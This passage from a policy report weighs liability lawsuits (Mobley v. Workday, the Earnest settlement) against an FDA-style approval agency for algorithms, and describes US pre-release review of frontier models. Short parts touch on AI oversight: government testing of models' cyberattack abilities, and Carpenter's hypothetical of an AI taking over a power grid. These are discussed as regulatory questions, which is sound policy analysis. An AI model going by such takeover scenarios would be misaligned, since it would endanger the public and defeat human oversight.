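A Massachusetts settlement came closer to continuing oversight, though only of one company. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced that Earnest Operations, a student lender, would pay $2.5 million over its automated lending. According to the attorney general, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and a separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The attorney general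 also objected that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects. Under the settlement, the company must test them and keep written rules for managing them.

The case against Earnest included its failure to test, so ignorance did not protect the company. But the case ended in a settlement, which puts the state's evidence under less scrutiny than a trial would and does not bind other lenders.

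### Workday after nearly four years

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have to go through the same steps without a state's help. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools, and all of them rejected him, some within hours, according to an article by Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, which relays reporting by Reuters.

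A long run of rejections is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. In 2024, according to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made more than 27 million job offers, so an average application had about a 7.6% chance of success. If each application were independent, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. Among a million people who each made 100 applications, about 375 would have such a run by chance, and many more would have one because employers did not want their skills.

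The court has so far ruled mostly on who may sue and under which laws. It rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, which depend on a practice's unequal effects and need no proof of intent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an "employment agency" but agreed it could be an "agent", because employers had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

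The June 2026 ruling under California law made that theory more useful to the plaintiffs. In *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that advises employers, explain that an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, even if the employer that hired it could not be. Applicants from other states may also use California law, because they allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. The judge dismissed a late claim about Asian American applicants but kept a disability claim, in which a cancer survivor with asthma alleges that software can infer illness from clues such as employment gaps.

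This allegation may answer one of Workday's main defences. The company told Fortune (2025) that its tools "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics" such as race, age or disability. Software that fits this description can still rank people lower for employment gaps caused by cancer treatment.

None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminates. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a company asking a court to dismiss a claim is arguing that the plaintiff would have no case even if every allegation were true. The age claim passed another undemanding test in May 2025, when the court let other applicants join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls that test a "low bar". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believes this was the country's first such ruling on age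 discrimination by AI in hiring.

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs suing Workday asked the judge to let them sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request, challenged their evidence and asked the judge to break up the existing age group as well. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also says that two different companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data. If the judge agrees with Workday after the hearing on 9 March 2027, applicants may have to sue one at a time, and statistics seldom prove an individual's case.

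### The federal retreat since 2025

The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, once supported Mobley. It later removed its guidance on AI in hiring. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

Workers may still sue for disparate impact, which Congress wrote into federal employment law in 1991 and the order did not repeal. But an impact ratio of 0.70 helps them less when no federal investigator will demand the employer's records at public expense. They have to find a lawyer who expects to recover enough money to pay for the data and the experts.

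The retreat also makes an audit a worse investment for employers. Suppose a successful case against an employer with biased software would cost it $5 million, while an audit and repairs would cost $100,000. If the chance of such a case is 3%, the expected loss is $150,000, so the audit and repairs are worth paying for. If the chance falls to 1%, the expected loss is only $50,000, which is less than they cost.

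O'Neil's own business is consistent with this. In *The potential for harm when algorithms take over bureaucracies and policies* (2024), she listed the Federal Trade Commission and other federal agencies among her clients. By 2026 federal agencies had stopped hiring her firm for this work, and she said its private clients had disappeared after Trump's re-election because most of them had come to her out of fear of regulators or lawsuits. She says TikTok asked her three times to help defend a lawsuit. She turned the company down, then set up a non-profit, OCEAN, to analyse data for plaintiffs' lawyers who cannot afford an expert. The lawyers are eager for free help, but she finds it hard to get foundation funding.

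In 2025, Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, a briefing for employers, predicted few or no new federal disparate impact cases about AI tools but more from state agencies and private plaintiffs. The Massachusetts settlement fits that forecast. State attorneys general can demand documents under their own discrimination and consumer laws, and they do not need a class of applicants. But an applicant's protection then depends on where she lives and on her attorney general's priorities.

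Private plaintiffs' chances also depend on where they sue. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, whose territories include Chicago and Miami, have agreed with that view, but a federal court in California rejected it in 2017. The age claim against Workday has survived so far, but an appeal could still end it.

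### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

Federal regulators are still investigating AI companies. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI, including documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry reportedly began that summer. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the Commission then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

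The Commission did this under its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, without needing a new AI law. It can use that power before anyone has proved harm. The job applicants suing Workday had to spend years in court before they could obtain any of the company's data. If the Commission wanted to know whether hiring software gives older applicants lower scores, it could start by demanding the vendor's records and questioning its engineers.

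The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, only for breaking a rule or an earlier order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the Commission's main method of making companies repay consumers. The Commission can still change a company's conduct. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the Commission alleged that the chain's system had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters.

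The standard also leaves gaps. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers, so a vendor that promises little is harder to accuse of deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Lawyers could argue for years about whether an impact ratio of 0.70 meets that test. Enforcement also depends on whom the Commission chooses to investigate. The 2026 demands show that it can get evidence from powerful companies, but they are not findings that anyone broke the law, and they do little for applicants while the government has other priorities.

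### The incentive not to test

A company that suspects its software is biased may be safer not measuring the bias. New York City would require it to publish a bad result, but even an unpublished one may reach the applicants' lawyers, who can use it to show that the company knew about the bias. If the company never measures, the lawyers have to assemble the data themselves. According to O'Neil, most companies do not expect to get into trouble anyway.

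A company can ask its lawyers to commission the audit and then try to keep the results confidential as legal advice. That encourages testing but hides the results from the people they concern. US lending law offers a narrower protection. A lender may keep the results of a "self-test" for discrimination from regulators and plaintiffs if it corrects any likely violation. But the test has to create new information, for example by using people who pose as borrowers. Analyzing the lender's existing loan files, which is how an auditor would normally calculate an impact ratio, is not protected.

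Another approach is to give companies a defence in court if they test for problems and fix them. In Massachusetts, an employer has a defence against a pay discrimination claim if it has reviewed its wages in good faith during the previous three years and made reasonable progress in closing unjustified gaps between men and women. Colorado's repealed AI Act would have given companies a similar defence against the state over automated decisions. A company would have had to find a violation through its own testing, fix it, and follow a recognised framework for managing risk.

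A defence of this kind seems better than secrecy, because a company has to disclose its testing to benefit from it. It could still protect a company that ran a weak test, so the law would have to specify what a good test includes. The defence also gives a company no reason to test if it expects never to face a claim, so the law has to penalise the failure to test, as the Massachusetts attorney general tried to do with Earnest.

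### Is it enough to pay afterwards?

Supporters of liability can say it places no burden on software that harms nobody. It doesn't make a small vendor wait for permission. A court can also examine how the software affected real applicants under one employer's settings, which no test before sale can fully predict. O'Neil herself has come to rely on lawsuits. She says state laws take years to have any effect and lobbyists cannot influence a jury, and she points to a recent verdict that made social media companies pay for one girl's anxiety and depression. New York City's weak enforcement of its audit law gives her some reason to prefer juries to city officials.

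This argument works if companies expect to pay for most of the harm they do. Suppose biased software costs applicants $450,000 and a case has an 8% chance of getting through every step. The expected penalty is $36,000. To make the employer account for all the harm, a court would have to order it to pay about $5.6 million when a case did succeed. Federal employment law does not allow this for disparate impact. Plaintiffs can recover back pay and obtain a change in the employer's practices, but they cannot get punitive damages.

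The delay is also serious. By the hearing in March 2027, Mobley will have been in court for four years, and the judge will only be deciding whether applicants may sue together. In one of those years, employers using Workday received hundreds of millions of applications. Workday will have spent years defending fair software if it wins, and if the software turns out to be unfair, the court will have to work out who missed out on a job long ago, using records that never included anyone's age.

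Higher penalties would not solve that last problem, because the defendant decides which records to keep. A law could require vendors and employers to keep every applicant's score, the software's settings, and the age, sex and race of applicants who agree to disclose them. It could also require them to report the results regularly, as O'Neil wanted payday lenders to do. Applicants who sued would then start with most of the data that those suing Workday still lack, and companies would find it harder to remain ignorant. The proposal to rescind the EEOC's recordkeeping requirements would move federal law in the opposite direction.

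Better records would help most with harms that money can repair, like an illegal fee. They would do less for someone the police arrest because of a false match, and a vendor that causes enough damage may go bankrupt before it pays anyone. The case for requiring evidence before use is much stronger in these cases than for software that sorts job applications.

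## The case for and against an approval agency modelled on the FDA

Drug companies already work under the kind of rule that O'Neil wants for algorithms. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed evidence that the drug works and is safe enough to use. Several proposals would create a similar agency for AI. Opponents answer that it would delay useful software, protect large companies and struggle to test systems that can do almost anything. Both sides usually argue from how the FDA regulates drugs, but its much more lenient treatment of medical software may be a better guide to what an AI agency would do.

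### How the FDA approves a drug

A drug company first tests a substance in the laboratory and on animals to find out whether it is safe enough to give to people. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which the agency can block. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes three phases of trials. In Phase 1, the company looks for a safe dose, usually in fewer than 100 people. In Phase 2, it tests the drug on up to several hundred people who have the disease, to see whether it works and what side effects it has. Phase 3 involves up to 3,000 people and can last four years.

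Before a trial starts, the company and the FDA agree on its end points, the outcomes that will count as success. This stops the company from searching the results for anything that improved and calling it the goal. A cancer trial might measure how many patients are alive after five years, but the FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate end point, such as a shrinking tumour, which appears sooner and should predict survival.

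The company submits all its evidence in an application. FDA staff examine the data, sometimes inspect the company's records, and may consult a committee of outside experts. They weigh benefits against risks for a particular use, so they might accept severe side effects in a drug for a deadly cancer but not in one for headaches. If they approve the drug, they also approve a label that states its uses, doses and dangers, and they can require further studies.

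A trial of 3,000 people can still miss rare harms, just as a software test with 3,000 cases can. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm from doctors and companies and searches health records, and it can change a drug's label or withdraw approval. Merck took its painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, because a new trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

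The FDA has much less power over a company once its drug is on sale. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a preliminary essay by a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, cites a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

### Tutt's agency for algorithms

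Congress gave the FDA most of these powers after disasters. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture for safety, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress also required evidence that drugs work.

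Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that the United States should create an agency for algorithms before a disaster happens. Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thinks machine learning resembles medicine because people can discover that a drug or an algorithm works without knowing why, or what else it will do. His example is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, and whose engineers could only guess why.

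The agency would have three roles. It would set standards, require disclosure, and decide whether companies could sell the most dangerous algorithms. To choose which ones to regulate, it might sort them into five types:

| Type | Tutt's nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Varies, but in ways people can easily predict and explain |
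| 2 | Black box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, meaning that it matches human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

Most algorithms would fall into the lower types and go unregulated. But the scale measures how hard an algorithm is to understand, and a simple algorithm can do a lot of damage. A rule that rejects every applicant with a gap in employment is Type 0, and it would shut out many people who have had cancer. Chatbots have already passed versions of the Turing test, so one that suggests recipes could be assigned a higher type than software that ranks job applicants. An agency would also have to consider what an algorithm is used for, as the EU's AI Act does.

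Tutt's sample performance standards depend on what the software is used for. For hiring software, he turns the four-fifths guideline into a condition of approval. The vendor would have to show "with 95% confidence" that the software does not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%.

A small sample protects the employer when an auditor has to prove a disparity, but under Tutt's standard it keeps the vendor out of the market. Suppose a test selects 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 1.00, but with so few people the true ratio could be as low as 0.70, so the vendor fails. If the test still selected 30% of each group, the vendor would need to test about 260 men and 260 women to pass. This gives the vendor a good reason to collect more data.

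The same approach can require more evidence than anyone could gather before sale. Tutt suggests that a self-driving car should have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, also with 95% confidence. Even a car that never had a fatal accident would have to drive about 265 million miles to meet this standard. An agency would have to accept weaker evidence at first, such as simulations, and perhaps allow the car on only a few roads. Tutt's plan permits conditional approval, so the agency might approve an algorithm for highways only and punish anyone who used it elsewhere.

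The agency could choose how much disclosure to require, from confidential inspection by outside experts to publication of technical details. Tutt also wants it to decide how to divide liability among the people who write, sell and use an algorithm.

### Making companies find out

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which draws on discussions among experts on drugs and on AI, emphasises that approval produces knowledge about products, a benefit largely separate from blocking bad ones. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that wants to sell a drug has to produce evidence. The FDA then adds its own analysis and publishes some of the results, and other companies and researchers learn from them.

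A very rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but losing the right to sell is much worse. Carpenter adds that drug companies keep bringing new products to the FDA, so they have a long-term interest in its trust. Because the agency usually demands more proof than a company would need to convince itself, companies also run more experiments than they otherwise would.

AI Now Institute particularly wants evidence that AI products work. For hiring software, an approval agency could demand the evidence about job performance that New York City's audits leave out. The vendor might have to agree on an end point, such as how many of the people hired are still doing good work after two years. Managers' ratings after three months could be the surrogate. But if the managers are prejudiced, their ratings would be biased and so a poor stand-in for job performance, as health spending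 was for patients' needs.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on who benefits from the product and who is harmed by it. A patient gets both the benefits and the side effects of a drug, and a doctor with a duty to the patient usually chooses it. With hiring software, the employer gets most of the benefits and applicants suffer from the mistakes, so an agency would have to consider more than whether the employer was satisfied.

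The AI Now Institute does not take a position on whether to create a new agency. Many of its experts concluded that AI does not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". The Ada Lovelace Institute goes further and recommends requiring regulators' approval before the sale of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Existing sector regulators would also approve high-risk uses. Developers would have to tell regulators about large training runs in advance and submit to outside audits.

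### The conditions for approval to work

Carpenter is more doubtful. He defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a regulator's power of veto, and asks what has to be true for the combination to work. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the company responsible for it. It must know which harms to look for and be able to count them. It also has to see that development and testing are taking place. Carpenter compares drugs with frontier models on these points. Hiring software, which he does not discuss, falls somewhere in between:

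| Condition | Drugs | Hiring software | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A molecule | A version of the software, though employers change its settings | A model that others can modify and build on |
| A responsible company | The company that applies for approval | The vendor, and sometimes the employer | A few known developers, but perhaps many people who modify their models |
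| Harms that people can name and count | Usually, such as liver damage | Often, such as unequal selection rates | Often not, and some have never happened |
| Visible development and testing | Registered trials | Only if a law requires it | Perhaps, because large training runs use so much computing power |

An approval agency would have to decide whether each modified version of an approved model needs its own approval. Requiring this could leave the agency with thousands of versions to examine, and it would probably examine them badly. But if only the original needs approval, someone could turn an approved model into a dangerous one without any review.

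Uncertainty about harms may be harder to deal with. A drug reviewer can estimate the risk of liver damage because doctors have spent a century learning how it happens, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI system taking over a power grid. Carpenter suggests experts should systematically imagine harms that have not happened yet, as military planners do in war games. He calls this "speculative pathology", and warns regulators not to choose the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

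Carpenter does not rule out approval of frontier models. Approval would be easier if a few large companies continued to dominate the industry, because a regulator could keep track of them. The FDA took most of a century to develop its system for drugs, and Carpenter suggests that governments might start with AI by requiring companies to register their models and report problems, then decide from experience what else to require.

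### The AI that the FDA already regulates

In medicine, the FDA already decides which AI products companies may sell. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the agency's list in September 2026. The list leaves out some devices because, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for terms related to AI.

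An older FDA bulletin lists three routes to market for medical devices. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, most resembles the process for drugs. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that pose less risk. 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law, requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Nearly all AI medical devices authorised by the FDA take the 510(k) route. *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports on a study of 1,430 devices authorised up to the end of 2025. Of these, 1,376 (96%) had 510(k) clearance. The agency authorised 331 in 2025, compared with fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014.

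Comparing each device with an older one avoids a lot of repeated testing. However, the older device may have entered the market by comparison with an even older one, and over several generations the products can drift from the one that regulators originally examined. If reviewers tolerated a loss of two percentage points in accuracy at each step, the sixth device in the chain could be ten points less accurate than the first.

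Few AI medical devices authorised by the FDA have gone through anything like a drug trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications about the 1,357 devices authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and only three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or a return to hospital.

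The other 1,354 may still be useful. Much of this software helps a radiologist find something in an image, and a company can test that on stored images without running a registered trial. But a program can spot more tumours without helping patients live longer, for instance if doctors ignore its warnings or it finds growths that would never have caused trouble. The FDA's experience with AI therefore supports only part of the AI Now Institute's argument. Approval makes companies produce the evidence the regulator asks for, but under the 510(k) route the FDA rarely asks for evidence that patients are better off.

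An agency for hiring software could easily come to approve products by equivalence too. After it approved one ranking tool, other vendors would ask it to accept theirs as equivalent, and with hundreds of applications waiting, it would be tempted to agree.

The FDA's treatment of updates is a more encouraging precedent. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make to its software. Once the agency approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, although a new use still needs new approval. A hiring vendor that retrains its model every month could get approval for its method of retraining and for the tests each new version must pass. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a hiring vendor will approve its own plan for such changes.

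The FDA is still working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. According to The Medical Futurist, it had not authorised any such device by September 2026. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Yet anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain, and the chatbot does not need FDA authorisation because its developer does not sell it as a medical device.

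### What a delay can cost

Critics often cite the FDA's delay in approving beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. By the mid-1970s, European doctors could prescribe several that the FDA had not approved. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA approved no beta blocker for preventing deaths after a heart attack until timolol in November 1981. If Wardell's estimate was about right, tens of thousands of Americans may have died because of the wait.

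The FDA's defenders can reply that a faster agency might have approved practolol as well as timolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. European trials had suggested since about 1974 that beta blockers helped after a heart attack, but the large Norwegian trial that established timolol's benefit was not published until April 1981, seven months before the FDA approved the drug. The case shows that waiting for evidence can kill people, and also that the drug with the most impressive estimate was dangerous.

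Critics also point out that officials have a reason to be too slow. Congress will question them if they approve a drug that kills people, but the people who die because a drug was delayed are hard to identify, and their families will probably never know that it could have saved them.

Delay may also be a bigger commercial problem for software than for drugs. A successful drug can sell for decades, but if a company replaces its AI model every year, a three-month review uses up a quarter of the model's commercial life. Supporters can answer that reviews do not have to be slow. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary drug application within ten months of accepting it and on an urgent one within six. An AI agency could set shorter deadlines, let companies release products in stages, or review updates under a plan agreed in advance. It would still have to decide what happens if it missed a deadline,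 because if the product went on sale automatically, a company could benefit from answering the agency's questions slowly.

### When a review breaks even

A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to agree on. Suppose that a three-month review costs the public $30 million in lost benefits. Without a review, the system has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If it does have the fault, the review has a 60% chance of catching it in time. The expected harm that the review prevents is

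0.05 × 0.60 × $1 billion = $30 million

so the review exactly breaks even. More generally, it is worthwhile if

p × c × H > D

where p is the chance of harm without a review, c is the chance that the review catches the fault, H is the size of the harm and D is the cost of the delay. Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

| Input | Value in the example | An opponent's value | Net result | A supporter's value | Net result |
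|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 5% | 1% | –$24 million | 10% | +$30 million |
| Size of harm | $1 billion | $200 million | –$24 million | $10 billion | +$270 million |
| Chance of catching it | 60% | 20% | –$20 million | 90% | +$15 million |
| Cost of delay | $30 million | $90 million | –$60 million | $10 million | +$20 million |

All these values are invented, and for a new kind of system most of the real ones would be guesses. People disagree most about the size of the harm because it has no obvious upper limit. If someone thinks there is a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the same review prevents $600 million of expected harm, 20 times the cost of the delay. Statistics about ordinary software failures will not persuade someone who thinks that chance is zero.

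The estimates are easier to make for hiring software. In the earlier example, a biased ranking of 2,000 applicants cost women about $450,000 in lost interviews. Losses would reach $1 billion after about 2,200 similar rounds of hiring. A vendor with thousands of customers could cause losses that large, but one with ten customers could not, so a three-month review of its product would be hard to justify.

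The formula leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. A review can hold up harmless systems by mistake. If it delays 5% of them for another year, at the same $10 million a month, the expected cost rises by $5.7 million. But a developer that expects a review may also find and repair more faults before it applies. If that cuts the chance of harm from 5% to 3%, it prevents $20 million of expected harm before the agency does anything, and the review itself prevents another $18 million. With both effects included, the expected benefits exceed the costs by about $2 million. Whether approval makes companies learn can therefore matter as much as how well the agency finds faults.

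### Who would benefit from a licence

Companies that can afford an expensive review may welcome one, because it keeps out competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability. The AI Now Institute notes that Microsoft had also lobbied for licensing, and asks whether it would mean stricter scrutiny or an advantage for established companies, though it could mean both.

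Critics can point to the cost of the FDA's approval process and the agency's ties to industry. A series of trials for a drug can cost tens of millions of dollars, which few small companies can pay. The agency depends on fees from the companies it reviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that fees provided about half of the FDA's roughly $8 billion budget in 2023, and the AI Now Institute cites an estimate of 65% for 2022. The FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spends them and whether it met its deadlines. Its former commissioner Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. The consulting firm McKinsey advised the agency on opioids while opioid makers were paying the firm to help them sell more of the drugs.

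Charging companies fees does not necessarily corrupt a regulator. The FDA is paid for reviewing a drug whether or not it approves it, and without the money it would review drugs more slowly. The danger is letting companies negotiate what the money buys. Congress could instead set a compulsory fee and let the agency decide how to spend it.

The record on AI devices also shows that approval does not always favour large companies. The study that AuntMinnie reports found 740 manufacturers with authorised AI devices, and 502 of them had only one. The 13 companies with the most devices accounted for 17% of the total. But small companies probably enter the market easily because 510(k) clearance requires relatively little evidence. A stricter agency would catch more bad products but also keep out more small companies, and it probably could not avoid this trade-off entirely.

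The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users, and help with compliance. Lighter requirements make sense for hiring software, where the damage grows with the number of applicants, but less sense for a model that could help somebody build a weapon, because one user might be enough to cause serious harm.

### Systems without one intended use

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use. Pfizer first developed Viagra to treat heart disease, and had to show that it worked for erectile dysfunction before the FDA approved it for that use. Doctors may still prescribe a drug for other uses, but they have professional duties and patients can sue them. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and the public can use it without going through anyone like a doctor.

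The AI Now Institute thinks approval works best for finished applications. A tester can find out whether a product works for a given purpose, but may never manage to list every harm a base model could cause. The institute would at least require developers of base models to document their models, including the training data, so that companies building applications could test their own products properly.

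The Ada Lovelace Institute replies that some risks arise in the base model and spread to everything built on it. If a model has learned a racial stereotype, hundreds of products may inherit it, and testing each of them separately would be wasteful. The institute therefore wants approval to be required for both the base model and the products built on it. The two institutes disagree less than it seems, because a regulator could test a base model for a short list of serious dangers without claiming to have checked every use, and still require separate approval before anyone used the model to rank job applicants.

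Enforcing that separate approval would be difficult. The agency could find vendors that advertise hiring software, but it would have more trouble finding recruiters who use a general-purpose chatbot instead. The industry is also hard to define. The AI Now Institute points out that if it includes companies that build AI for internal use, then Walmart is an AI company.

### One agency or many

Any AI regulator would need many experts. The FDA employs about 18,000 people, and Carpenter notes that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Only a few hundred specialists now evaluate frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles many complaints about AI, had a budget of $430 million in 2023, about a twentieth of the FDA's.

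Tutt argues that this shortage is a reason to put the experts in one agency. Fifty states or ten federal agencies would compete for the same people and write conflicting rules. If the same algorithm one day drives cars and flies planes, the regulators of each might treat it differently and not learn from each other. He also draws on Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's argument for a new agency to protect borrowers. They found that only one existing agency was motivated to protect consumers, and that the power to do so belonged to others.

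Opponents of a new agency prefer to rely on sector regulators, which know what goes wrong in their own fields. An expert on machine learning may not know which qualifications an accountant needs, or why two drivers with the same record have different accident rates. Sector regulators also already exist, and the FDA could review software that reads X-rays without a separate AI regulator. But most sector regulators cannot refuse permission to sell a product. The EEOC, for instance, can investigate an employer that uses biased software, but it cannot stop a vendor from releasing the software.

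The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact cases supports both sides of the argument. It favors a new agency because it is an example of the lack of motivation that Bar-Gill and Warren described. But a president who can redirect the EEOC could also redirect an algorithm agency, and then there might be no other regulator left to do the work. Tutt wanted his agency to be politically independent and took as a model the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Bar-Gill and Warren's proposal inspired. In 2020, however, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove the bureau's director at will.

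The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal to divide the work looks more practical than either extreme. A central body would examine foundation models and give technical help to sector regulators, which would approve particular uses. Employment would still need a regulator with the power to refuse approval.

Even a well-staffed agency would depend on the industry for computing power. Testing large models takes a great deal of it, and the AI Now Institute warns that the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell AI products that the agency would have to review.

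### What Congress and the courts would allow

No federal agency has a general power to approve AI systems, and the 2026 executive order on frontier models did not give any agency that power. Congress would have to pass a law to grant it, and recent Supreme Court decisions mean Congress would have to write the law carefully.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Whether companies may release AI models would almost certainly be such a question. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended judges' deference to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. If Congress required agency approval for "high-risk algorithms" without defining the term, a vendor could argue in court that its product was not high-risk, and the judge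 would not have to accept the agency's view.

The AI Now Institute recommends that the law explicitly give the agency authority to interpret its terms, which *Loper Bright* still permits. But if that authority is too broad, a court could rule that Congress has handed over its power to make law. This is a problem for Tutt, who wants a broad mandate so that the agency can respond to algorithms nobody has thought of yet.

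The First Amendment's protection of free speech is another obstacle. Courts are especially hostile to laws that make people get the government's permission before they speak. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, or that choosing what it will say is an editorial decision like a newspaper's. Even compulsory disclosure could face a challenge, although courts are more tolerant of rules that make companies reveal plain facts about their products. The AI Now Institute suggests that an approval law might be safer from such challenges if it restricted a product's sale instead of its marketing.

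These objections are weaker for hiring software. The government already regulates employers' decisions to reject applicants, and a score does not become free speech just because a computer produced it. Congress could name the decisions it wanted to cover, such as hiring, lending and insurance, and specify what evidence a vendor must provide. Such a law would leave the agency fewer ambiguous terms to defend in court, but it would not cover the release of frontier models.

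## Government review of frontier models before release in the United States

Congress has never required AI developers to get permission before they release a model. But in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, and it asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. The White House denies that it licenses AI models. Critics on the left and the right think it does, and several want Congress to replace the current arrangement with one that has published rules.

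### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests frontier models for dangers to national security. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements that provide for evaluating models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

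Developers decide how much access government examiners get. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), co-written by former AI advisers at NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), describes this access as discretionary, confidential and negotiated separately for each release.

The White House wanted more than this after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April 2026. President Trump was due to sign an executive order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony because he was concerned that it could slow American companies in their race with China. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. The final version cut this to 30 days and added a clause stating that the review was not compulsory.

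### The executive order of 2 June

Most of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns the defence of computer systems, but Section 3 deals with the release of frontier models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI.

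It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model before everyone else. A trusted partner might use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before attackers could exploit them.

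The order's review period of up to 30 days ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. Summaries of the order, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, usually describe the period as running up to public release. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. If the government had a model for 30 days and the partners then had it for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

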